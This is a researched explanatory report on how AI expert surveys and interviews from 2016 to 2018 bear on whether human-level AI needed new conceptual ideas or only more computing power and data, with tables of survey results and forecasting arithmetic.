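# What AI researchers said from 2016 to 2018 about whether human-level AI needed new ideas

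## The question and the state of AI in 2016 to 2018

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability. Nobody had built one by 2016, and AI researchers disagreed about what it would take. Most recent progress in the field had come from deep learning, a family of methods that kept improving as researchers gave them more data and faster computers. Human-level AI might eventually come from giving these methods more data, computing power and engineering, or it might require one or more conceptual breakthroughs, meaning new ideas about how to build or train AI.

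Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups surveyed AI experts about the future of the field, and the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent figures at length. Most of the survey questions were about dates and few were about methods, so anyone who wants to know what the experts thought of deep learning has to work out how much their predicted dates show about it.

### Neural networks and symbolic AI

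A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, which only loosely resemble brain cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the first layer might hold the pixels of an image and the last layer the ten possible answers, 0 to 9. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. "Deep" refers to the number of layers, not to depth of understanding.

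Training sets the weights. At the start they are random, and so are the answers. The training program compares an answer with the correct one, measures the error, works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it (backpropagation), and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller (gradient descent). For a single weight *w* the rule is

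*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂E/∂*w*

where E is the error, ∂E/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as *w* changes, and η is a small step size. After enough repetitions the network turns inputs into outputs by a route that no programmer wrote down. The image classifier that set off the boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable weights, and its designers trained it on about a million pictures, as the psychologist Gary Marcus noted in *Deep Learning* (2018), a critical review of the field.

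Deep networks can learn in several ways. In supervised learning, they train on examples that people have already labeled, such as "dog" or "no dog". Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, estimated that this accounted for perhaps 95 percent of practical applications. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error, getting a reward when it succeeds and adjusting itself to earn more. It needs so many practice runs that researchers used it mainly for games and for tasks they could simulate at high speed. Unsupervised learning uses unlabeled data, much as small children learn a language mostly by listening. Ford called it one of the most promising routes forward and one of the hardest.

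Symbolic AI is a different tradition, which flourished after neural networks fell out of favour in the 1960s. Its programs store facts and rules explicitly and derive conclusions by logic. A program that contains the rule "a parent's parent is a grandparent" can apply it at once to any family. Similarly, in Marcus's example, a person told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 knows straight away whether they have one. Marcus argued that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a definition.

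Symbolic programs also had problems. People usually had to write the knowledge in, and the number of possible chains of reasoning grows very rapidly as facts and rules are added. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019), a catalogue of ways to combine symbolic reasoning with machine learning, lists this growth alongside deep learning's need for large amounts of data and its tendency to fail on slightly altered inputs.

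### What systems could do by late 2018

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Its deep networks suggested moves and evaluated positions, while a search procedure looked ahead through possible replies. By October 2017 DeepMind had built AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself and beat the original 100–0.

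The AI Index (2018), a Stanford-based annual collection of data on the field, listed other tasks on which machines had reached or approached human performance. Image classifiers got under 3 percent of a standard test wrong, compared with about 5 percent for people. Microsoft and IBM came close to human accuracy in transcribing one collection of telephone conversations, and a Microsoft system translated Chinese news stories into English at a human level. A network trained on 129,450 clinical images classified skin cancers about as well as 21 dermatologists. The poker program Libratus, which did not use deep learning, beat four top players over 120,000 hands. OpenAI Five, a team of five networks for the video game Dota 2, practised the equivalent of 180 years of play every day. It beat amateur teams under restricted rules but lost to professionals.

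The same compilers warned that these tasks were highly specific, and that success on them was no evidence that a system could generalise. Small changes to a task could make a system fail. Marcus described an experiment at the company Vicarious on a system that had mastered the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The system failed when the researchers moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. In another experiment, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent.

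Training also took far more examples and practice than people need. According to the background notes in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), networks often needed hundreds of examples to recognise a new kind of object, and DeepMind's original Atari system needed hundreds of hours of play to outperform professional game testers on 47 percent of games. The notes add that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee Sedol's lifetime.

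Language is harder to summarise because progress was fast as the period ended. GLUE, a set of nine language tests, appeared in May 2018. Within months, researchers had closed about half the gap between the first baseline and ordinary human performance. The leading system was BERT, a language model that used the 2017 transformer design. On a set of difficult grade-school science questions, the best score rose from 27 to 42 percent between April and November 2018. Most of those questions offered four answers, so blind guessing would earn about 25 percent. Conversation was further behind. The AI Index (2017) said that chatbots fell far short of human dialogue, that AI systems had far less common sense than a five-year-old, and that nobody had a good way to measure either.

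### Three positions on what was missing

Researchers could look at this record and draw quite different conclusions about deep learning. Their views fall roughly into three positions:

1. Scaling known methods is enough, where scaling means giving a method more computing power, more data and a larger model. An early example is the type of forecast that Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, labelled "Moore's law hence AI": human-level AI arrives when computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second.
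2. Neural networks are the right basis but need new ideas. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, told Ford that its central concepts were here to stay but were not enough to reach AGI.
3. Neural networks must be combined with or replaced by other methods. Marcus held that deep learning would have to be supplemented by other techniques, with symbolic methods a leading candidate.

Bengio and Marcus both thought human-level AI needed new ideas. They agreed on many of deep learning's weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of labelled data and its poor results in unfamiliar situations, but disagreed about how to fix them. Bengio thought networks lacked basic ingredients such as a grasp of cause and effect, and hoped they could learn it by acting in virtual worlds. Marcus wanted to add operations on variables, which are built into symbolic programs. According to *The Neuro-Symbolic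 Brain* (2022), Bengio considered deep learning adequate for fast, intuitive tasks and believed it could evolve to handle slow, deliberate reasoning, while Marcus favoured a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods. Bengio's call for new ideas was therefore not a rejection of neural networks, and a survey that recorded only whether researchers thought new ideas were needed would miss his disagreement with Marcus.

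The positions also overlap. Ford counted AlphaGo among the triumphs of deep learning, while Marcus counted it as a hybrid. Both descriptions are fair, since AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search procedure. The distinction between scaling and new ideas is similarly open to argument. If a new network layout makes it practical to train on ten times more data, one researcher might call it good engineering and another a conceptual breakthrough. So two people can expect much the same future and still give different answers because they disagree about what counts as new.

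### Why the answer matters for forecasting

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that takes money and effort but no surprising idea, and people are reasonably good at predicting how long it will take. If scaling is enough to reach human-level AI, the remaining work is grind, and a forecaster can start from trends in hardware and budgets. According to the AI Index (2019), the computing power used for leading AI results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months after that.

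Suppose the largest training runs use an amount of computing power C₀, human-level AI would take an amount C, and the amount in use doubles every *d* years. The wait is then

*t* = *d* × log₂(C / C₀)

Nobody knows C, but the formula limits how much an error in C changes the forecast. A forecaster who is wrong about C by a factor of a thousand is off by about ten doublings, which take twenty years at the older pace and just under three at the newer one. The forecaster also has to ask whether anyone will pay for the newer trend to continue. At a doubling every 3.4 months, computing power grows about 200,000-fold in five years. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles only every two years, a training run that cost $1 million at the start would cost about $36 billion at the end.

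No such calculation exists for an idea nobody has had. Armstrong and Sotala compared the problem to predicting when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was then more than 150 years old. Mathematicians at least knew precisely what they were trying to prove, but a forecaster who believes that AGI needs a missing insight usually cannot say what the insight is or how many more will be needed after it.

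In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) granted that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but pointed out that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular. If human-level AI depends on many modest ideas, they may arrive at a steady enough average rate to extrapolate, but averaging helps little if it depends on one or two big ones.

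Armstrong and Sotala concluded that a forecast from hardware trends is valid only if the forecaster has first shown that no new insight is necessary, and they often found this step missing. Survey answers have the same gap, because an expert who names 2050 may be extrapolating computing power or allowing a few decades for somebody to have the right idea, and the date doesn't show which.

### The surveys and interviews

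Five collections of expert opinion from around these years differ a good deal in how much they cover the reasons behind experts' forecast dates. Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, well before the AlphaGo match, and published the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. They counted anyone in two of their four groups twice, so their 170 responses may come from slightly fewer people. For the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences. The computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed AI researchers, roboticists and, for comparison, readers of an online article about Libratus.

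Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They showed respondents a graph of the rapid growth in computing power and asked how likely it was to continue. Ford let his interviewees revise their transcripts, which left room for reasons that a questionnaire cannot capture. However, he chose them for their prominence, so they are a poor guide to the field as a whole.

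| Source | Fieldwork | Published | Respondents | Methods, dates or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 2016 | 170 | Both |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 2017 | 352 | Mainly dates; also the effect of hardware, data and algorithms on past progress |
| Walsh | 2017 | 2018 | 849 (200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists, 548 non-experts) | Dates |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 2019 | 203 (164 complete) | Mainly dates; also two questions on computing power |
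| Ford | 2018 | 2018 | 23 | Both |

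## Survey questions about methods, ideas and computing power

Walsh's survey was about dates, but the other three each had at least one question about methods, ideas or computing power. None included a question about whether the methods of the day would be enough for human-level AI. Respondents chose approaches from a list, guessed how the previous decade would have gone with fewer ideas or more expensive computers, or estimated how much unlimited computing power would help. Their answers are only indirect evidence on that question, and small details of wording matter a good deal.

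### The list of research approaches

Müller and Bostrom began their fieldwork in November 2012, when deep learning had only just started to attract wide attention. They wrote to four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, who were mostly theorists and often sceptical of claims about easy progress (43 of 88 responded)
- participants in two conferences on AGI in Oxford, most of whom did technical work and wanted the field to return to general intelligence (72 of 111)
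- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26 of about 250)
- 100 of the most cited living authors in AI (29 of 100)

Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses to 549 invitations, or 31 percent, and 42 percent of the responses came from the AGI conferences. Some of the strongest critics did not take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that AI research was on the wrong track, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email and got three more answers, too few to show what the rest thought. The survey probably under-represents people who considered the whole enterprise misguided, who were the most likely to say that existing methods would fail.

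The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to HLMI, and respondents could select any number of 17 options.

| Approach | What it means | Share ticking it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | The study of how minds work | 47.9% |
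| Integrated cognitive architectures | Designs that join memory, perception and reasoning in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | Methods taken from how the brain computes | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | The family that includes deep learning | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | | 37.3% |
| Large-scale datasets | | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | AI that learns and acts through a body | 34.9% |
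| Other method(s) currently completely unknown | | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | A detailed software copy of a brain | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | Programs improved by variation and selection | 29.0% |
| Some other known method | One that at least one researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Logic-based systems | Symbolic AI | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | The mathematics of how briefly a program can describe data | 20.7% |
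| No method will ever contribute to this aim | | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | Complex behaviour from many simple agents | 13.6% |
| Robotics | | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | Diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another | 2.6% |

The shares add up to about 473 percent, so the average respondent ticked between four and five boxes. No approach was chosen by a majority of respondents. Cognitive science came first with about 81 ticks. Only 14 respondents gave psychology or cognitive science as their home discipline, while 107 gave computer science, so respondents' loyalty to their own field doesn't fully explain cognitive science's lead.

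Respondents holding any of the three positions on what was missing could have ticked neural networks, so the 39.6 percent for that option isn't the share of experts who believed in deep learning. Someone who thought scaling was enough might tick neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. Someone who thought networks needed new ideas might tick neural networks, neuroscience and unknown methods, and someone who wanted a hybrid might tick neural networks, cognitive science and logic-based systems. A fourth person might think networks useful but leave the box empty because other approaches would contribute more.

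About a third of respondents ticked the box for completely unknown methods, the option closest to a vote for a conceptual breakthrough. Those who left it empty may still have thought known methods were not enough, since the question was about which approaches might contribute *the most*. Between 7 and 40 percent of respondents could have ticked neural networks but not unknown methods, the combination that looks most like confidence in existing networks. The figure would be 7 percent if everyone who ticked unknown methods also ticked neural networks (39.6 − 32.5), and 40 percent if none of them did. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives only the totals, but the overlap can be counted from the anonymised data they put online.

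Some of the totals also suggest that people read the options in different ways. "Embodied systems" got 34.9 percent and "robotics" 4.1 percent, though a robot is the standard example of an embodied system. About 30 people ticked the option that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. But only 7 of the 170 answered "never" to the next question, which asked for the year by which HLMI would be as likely as not. Unless they skipped part of that question, at least 20 people seem to have thought both that no method would help and that HLMI would probably arrive. Perhaps they took the option to mean that no *single* method would be enough.

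The make-up of the sample affected at least one result. Among the AGI conference participants, 46 percent selected whole brain emulation, while none of the most cited authors did. About two thirds of its support came from the AGI participants. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant differences between groups on this question.

They had included the list to make people think about what HLMI would involve before naming a year, and to see whether supporters of different approaches would name different years. They called the options an eclectic mix and thought the particular choice mattered little. They found no relevant correlation between approach and date, not even a tendency for people who were waiting for a completely unknown method to give later dates than people who thought the ingredients already existed.

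This null result is weak evidence. The paper gives no coefficients, and the years people gave for a 50 percent chance of HLMI had a standard deviation of 153 years, so a modest link between methods and dates could easily go undetected. Still, the survey doesn't support inferring from an early date that an expert had faith in current methods.

Müller and Bostrom wrote in their closing discussion that "deep new insights might be needed" for progress to continue, but this was their own caveat and not a finding about their respondents.

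### What the 2016 questionnaire left out

The 2016 Expert Survey reached the right researchers at a better time, between 3 May and 28 June 2016, soon after the AlphaGo match. Grace and colleagues contacted authors from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 21 percent responded. The invitation did not reveal the subject, which made it less likely that strong views on the future of AI affected who took part. Respondents had worked in the field for 8.6 years on average, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents.

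The survey sampled only machine learning researchers, who were presumably more sympathetic to neural networks than AI researchers as a whole. Grace and colleagues defended this choice by noting that Walsh's broader sample had given similar dates for HLMI. They added that groups of experts might still differ on other topics, and the choice of method is an obvious candidate.

The survey had no question on what it would take to reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), including whether current methods would suffice. HLMI meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The full questionnaire, in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, covers when HLMI will arrive, when machines will be able to do particular jobs and 32 narrower tasks, what will happen after HLMI, and how much society should invest in safety research.

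Respondents might have volunteered a view on whether new ideas were needed in a few places. One was an optional box after the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which asked, "Which considerations were important in your answers to this question?" Respondents were chosen at random to see the box, and the conditions in the printout imply that about one in ten did. With 352 respondents, not all of whom got the HLMI question in that form, this would have produced a few dozen comments at best.

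The fourth of the seven pages came closest to the subject. It had three versions, and each respondent apparently got one. The first was about what had driven past progress, the second about progress in the respondent's own research area, and the third about disagreements and misunderstandings.

In the second version, respondents said how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If an area covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *t* years, the time remaining at the same pace is

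*t* × (1 − *f*) / *f*

so a quarter of the distance in ten years leaves thirty years to go. The calculation assumes that the rest of the road is like the part already travelled. A researcher who believed that a crucial idea was missing could express it only by making the fraction smaller, and the answer would then look just like that of a colleague who thought the remaining work was routine but slow. Two thirds of respondents (67 percent) said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 10 percent said the first half had been faster. The median time in the area was six years, so most were comparing the years just before and just after deep learning took off. They did not have to say why it had sped up.

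### Fewer ideas or dearer computers

The version of page four on the causes of progress had five hypothetical questions, and each person answered three of them, chosen at random. For each question, they had to imagine the past decade with less of one input and estimate, as a percentage, how much less progress there would have been. AI Impacts reports sample sizes that add up to 333, which fits 111 people giving three answers each.

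Only the item on algorithms mentions ideas. Respondents had to imagine half as much progress in algorithms, with the explanation "You might imagine this as conceptual insights being half as frequent." For hardware, they were told that computing costs had fallen 20-fold in ten years and had to imagine a 5-fold fall instead. AI Impacts reused the same five items in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which surveyed authors from the same two conferences. The last column gives those results.

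| Input | Imagined change | Answers in 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 59 | 50% | 50% |
| Hardware | Costs fall 5-fold, not 20-fold | 64 | 50% | 60% |
| Training data | Half the effort on datasets | 71 | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | Half the money | 68 | 40% | 35% |
| Researchers | Half the research effort | 71 | 30% | 25% |

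The 2016 respondents put ideas and cheap computing tied for first. The five losses add up to 210 percent, so they aren't shares of a whole and don't show that half of progress came from ideas and half from hardware. Money pays for researchers, computers and data, and researchers produce the algorithms, so a cut to one input is partly a cut to the others.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the two top answers are. Suppose first that the contributions of ideas and hardware simply add up. Halving the flow of ideas could then cost at most half of all progress, and only if ideas had been responsible for everything. For hardware, suppose that progress follows the logarithm of what a dollar buys, so that every doubling helps equally. A fall in costs from 20-fold to 5-fold takes away two doublings out of 4.3, and the largest possible loss is

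1 − log 5 / log 20 ≈ 46 percent

and again only if hardware had done everything. The median answers are at or above both ceilings, and ideas and hardware can't both have been the sole cause.

The answers make more sense if ideas and hardware multiply, so that halving either one roughly halves the result. Researchers need both a good network design and a machine fast enough to train it. This explanation is plausible for the decade in which researchers began training large networks on graphics chips, but it is inferred from two medians that come from largely different people. Someone who got three items out of five had a 30 percent chance of getting both of these, so only about 33 people would have rated both ideas and hardware. The sample might equally have contained one group that credited ideas and another that credited hardware.

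The samples are also small. With 59 answers ranked by size, a 95 percent confidence interval for the median runs from about the 22nd answer to the 38th, and people usually give round numbers to questions like this, so a gap of ten points between two inputs could easily be chance. The example answers printed with each question may also have affected the results. The hardware item gave 75 and 20 as possible answers, the item on researchers gave 50 and 20, and the other three gave only 20. If people's answers moved towards these examples, the 75 would have raised the answers for hardware but not those for algorithms.

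The larger problem is that these answers are about past progress, so they don't show whether a researcher thought new ideas were still needed. A researcher who thought that the decade's crucial ideas were the ones that made deep networks trainable, and that only scaling remained, could answer 50 percent for algorithms. So could a colleague who thought that ideas had always mattered and that several more were needed. A critic of deep learning who was even more convinced that new ideas were needed might put the loss at only 10 percent, on the grounds that the field had spent ten years running old algorithms on faster computers and would get stuck once that stopped producing gains.

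Respondents also had to imagine only a halving in the supply of insights. To find out whether known methods would suffice, Grace and colleagues would have had to ask what would happen if no new insights arrived from 2016 onwards and everything else continued. The phrase "progress in AI algorithms" is broad too. Many improvements to algorithms are small adjustments that nobody would call conceptual breakthroughs, and respondents had to decide for themselves which kind to imagine because the gloss about insights didn't specify.

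The answers to this question show that machine learning researchers in 2016 did not, on the whole, credit the boom to hardware alone. If they had considered insights a minor factor, the median loss would have been far below 50 percent. Anyone extrapolating from hardware trends would therefore have had to assume that insights would keep coming at about the same rate, which is a weaker assumption than that no more were needed.

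Respondents in later rounds gave more weight to hardware and data. In 2022 the median was 60 percent for hardware and 50 percent for data, while algorithms stayed at 50. When Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the question in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents again thought that more expensive computing would have reduced progress the most. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, algorithms had by then dropped from joint first to the bottom of the list, along with researcher effort. The preprint nevertheless presents the fairly even spread across the five inputs as evidence against the common view that cheap computing was the main driver of progress.

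In the 2023 round, far more people than expected answered 0 or 100 percent. An answer of 100 percent for algorithms would mean that AI would have made no progress in ten years if insights had been half as frequent, which hardly anyone can have believed. Grace, Sandkühler and their co-authors suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question. The 2016 wording was nearly identical, so the same confusion may well affect the earlier medians too.

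### What researchers thought outsiders got wrong

People who got the third version of page four had to say how far public concern about AI risk rested on misunderstandings of AI research. They could then answer an open question: "What do you think are the most important misunderstandings, if there are any?" Of the 118 people who answered the first question, 74 wrote something for the second. One person at AI Impacts sorted the answers into categories and another checked the sorting.

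The most common category, with 13 of the 74 answers (18 percent), was that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress. Another 10 answers were that people overestimate the state of the art in some other way, and 9 were that people underestimate how far away general or open-ended abilities are. Only 2 were that people *overestimate* how far away strong AI is, which here means roughly the same as AGI. Most of the remaining answers were about other topics, such as the idea that AI would end up in conflict with humans (11), the influence of fiction (7) and the belief that AI would be human-like or sentient (6).

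In *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, Grace (2017) thought that the first three categories expressed basically one view. In Grace's paraphrase, the famous successes are a large part of everything AI can do, systems often fail on slight variations of the same task, and the problems they handle have to be very well specified. Grace also paraphrased the view as holding that even an AI that could live successfully as a rat would be wildly ambitious, and that "We don't know how to make general AI at all."

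That sentence is the closest thing in the 2016 survey to a statement that new ideas were needed, and a later writer could easily report it as the opinion of machine learning researchers. But the wording was Grace's own, and Grace presented the synthesis as a guess. The categories describe how far away AGI is, not why. A researcher can think AGI is a long way off because nobody knows how to build it, or because the known route needs a million times more computing power than anyone has, and "at this rate" fits either reason.

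The three categories on distance and the state of the art also cover just 13 to 32 people. The exact number is unclear because one answer could go into several categories (the counts add up to 102, from 74 people). Even 32 is only 27 percent of the 118 people who reached the question, and the other 86 may have agreed, disagreed or been thinking about something else.

The ratio of 13 to 2 is still striking, but part of it must come from the question, which was about the mistakes of people who *worry* about AI. Respondents would naturally think of worriers who expect AGI too soon, and had less reason to mention complacent people who expect it too late. Grace also suggested that researchers may misunderstand the disagreement. Many of them take it for granted that nobody needs to worry about a danger decades before it arrives, so they assume that anyone who does worry expects AGI soon. If so,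 some of the 13 were correcting a forecast that the worriers had never made.

### Computing power without limit

In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked two questions that were more directly about scaling. They approached attendees at random at three conferences and sent the questionnaire to the 406 people who gave an email address. Two of the conferences, ICML and IJCAI, were large general meetings held back to back in Stockholm in July. The third was a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague in August, which included the annual AGI conference and a workshop on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

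| Conference | Addresses | Complete responses | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML and IJCAI | 286 | 119 | 41.6% |
| Human-level AI conference | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| All | 406 | 164 | 40.4% |

These rates are calculated from the counts. The paper gives 37.5 percent for ICML and IJCAI and 50.6 percent for the Prague conference, which are inconsistent with those counts. Another 39 people started the survey but didn't finish it. A journal version by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2020) is titled *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, which is different enough that a reader could mistake it for a second survey.

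Most of the questions were about how soon AI could take over various shares of paid human work. The last page had an OpenAI graph showing that computing power had doubled about every three and a half months over the previous six years. Respondents estimated the probability that this trend would continue for five years and for ten. In their combined forecast, it had a more than 75 percent chance of lasting ten years.

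Taken literally, this prediction implies about 34 such doublings in ten years, which would multiply computing power by roughly 20 billion. Even if a dollar bought twice as much computing power every two years, a training run that cost $1 million at the start would cost about $650 trillion at the end, several times the annual output of the world economy.

Most of the respondents probably didn't do this sum. The graph had a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line, and extending that line a few centimetres doesn't feel reckless. They may also have answered a looser question, such as whether the use of computing power would keep growing very fast. Either way, the result shows that a mixed group of AI conference-goers expected far more computing power to go into training, but not what they thought it would achieve. Someone could be sure that companies would build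 ever larger networks and still be sure that these would never amount to general intelligence.

In their second question, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited computing resources. Most respondents expected some benefit, and 51.2 percent (84 of 164) expected the pace of progress to at least double.

Whether that counts as a lot depends on what one compares it with. A rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law gives a rough scale. Suppose a fraction *c* of the time it takes to make progress goes on waiting for computing power, and the rest goes on everything else, such as having ideas, collecting data and writing code. Unlimited computing removes the first part and leaves the second, so progress becomes

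1 / (1 − *c*)

times as fast. To double the speed, *c* has to be one half. On this reading, about half the respondents thought that computing power accounted for at least half of what was holding AI back, and most of the others thought it accounted for less.

People who believed that scaling alone would lead to human-level AI should have given much higher answers. If known methods need only more computing power, then *c* is close to 1, and removing the limit should bring the remaining progress almost at once. The 51.2 percent includes both these people and those who expected no more than a doubling, so it is an upper limit on the number who believed in scaling alone, and probably well above the actual number. Everyone below the line thought the main constraint was something other than computing power. That could have been missing ideas or a shortage of data or skilled people, and the question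 did not distinguish between them.

A respondent could expect a large speed-up from unlimited computing power without thinking that scaling alone would produce AGI. In 2018 many university researchers had only a few graphics chips, and an experiment could take days or weeks. With unlimited computing power they could train larger models, but they could also test a hundred new ideas in the time it had taken to test one. A researcher convinced that AGI needed a conceptual breakthrough might have wanted unlimited computing power to look for it. Some respondents may have explained which use they had in mind, since 54 of them left 119 comments across the survey, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left discussion of those comments for later work.

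## Surveys that asked only for a date

The dates that researchers gave for human-level AI in surveys from 2016 to 2018 are weak evidence of whether they thought it needed new ideas. Small changes in wording moved the answers by decades, and respondents who explained their answers gave very different reasons. Most of the answers were late, and they are the main evidence used to argue that researchers thought ideas were missing. The argument is that researchers who thought neural networks only needed bigger computers would not have put human-level AI forty or a hundred years away.

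### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, suspected that the people Müller and Bostrom surveyed tended to expect early dates. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single anonymous question for him to 193 of its Fellows, researchers with a long record of important work. The question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows (41 percent) answered.

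| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and reported that 92.5 percent of the Fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. In *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment*, Walsh names Geoffrey Hinton and Ed Feigenbaum among those who replied. Hinton had built his career on neural networks and Feigenbaum on symbolic AI, but either could have chosen any of these answers without changing his views on methods.

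Some Fellows added comments. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* (2025) reprints three, only one of which gives a reason. That Fellow wrote, "We're competing with millions of years' evolution of the human brain," and added that single-purpose programs can sometimes beat people but the world isn't neatly divided into single problems. This fits the view that general intelligence needs new ideas, but doesn't rule out that a much larger network might become general. Another Fellow wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." The third comment insulted Bostrom, and Etzioni later apologised for printing it.

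Etzioni argued in an interview with Carmichael (2016), *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that AI would have to be able to reason, and that superhuman results on narrow tasks such as Go did not carry over to a broad range of tasks. Programmers still had to work out how to get from narrow, highly engineered systems to a general one. The Allen Institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science exam. Some 8,000 teams competed, and none scored above 60 percent on the multiple-choice questions. Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart* quotes Etzioni as saying that "AI is not a hardware problem" but largely an ill-defined software problem. Etzioni plainly thought that ideas were missing. The poll had no question about this, so it is unknown how many of the 80 Fellows agreed.

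In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to a different inference from the same numbers. Etzioni had presented the late dates as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. Russell was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years", and also one of the best-known people warning about the danger. He and Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had never asked about a threat, and that the headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Etzioni replied in print that claims about the risk should rest on data, which his poll had supplied. But the poll had collected only dates, and inferring opinions about the risk from them would wrongly count Russell among the unconcerned.

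Dafoe and Russell also mentioned Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They meant the story as a warning against underestimating human ingenuity, but it also bears on forecasts, because atomic energy still needed a new idea in 1933 and yet was not a long way off.

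Etzioni's question was also about AI above human level. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent to the 2016 Expert Survey gave a 50 percent chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within thirty years of HLMI. A Fellow who shared that view and expected human-level AI as early as 2030 could still have answered "more than 25 years".

### Dates for human-level AI

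Walsh's survey was mainly about jobs. Between 20 January and 5 February 2017, respondents marked which of 70 occupations they thought were at risk of automation within two decades. Only the last of the eight questions was about high-level machine intelligence, and it used Müller and Bostrom's definition. Respondents chose the years by which they thought its probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The options ranged from 2025 to 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never".

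For a 50 percent chance, the median date was 2061 among the AI researchers, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers of the online article. (Gruetzemacher and colleagues' summary swaps the two expert figures.) The experts' medians for a 90 percent chance fall after 2100, in an answer option with no end date, so they are rough at best.

Grace and colleagues had set a harder target, covering every task and not just most professions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided terms such as AGI and asked about percentages of paid tasks. They asked separately about many narrow systems working on different tasks and about a single, broadly capable system. The table gives median answers, with numbers of years converted to dates by counting from the survey year.

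| Survey | What had to be possible | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Walsh, AI researchers | The same | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, roboticists | The same | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh, readers | The same | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 |
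| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 99% of paid tasks, many narrow systems | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 99% of paid tasks, one broad system | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |

In the discussion, Walsh mentions manipulation, common sense and natural language understanding as fundamental areas in which AI still struggled. Those difficulties would explain the late dates, but this is Walsh's assessment, and none of the eight questions asked respondents whether they agreed with it.

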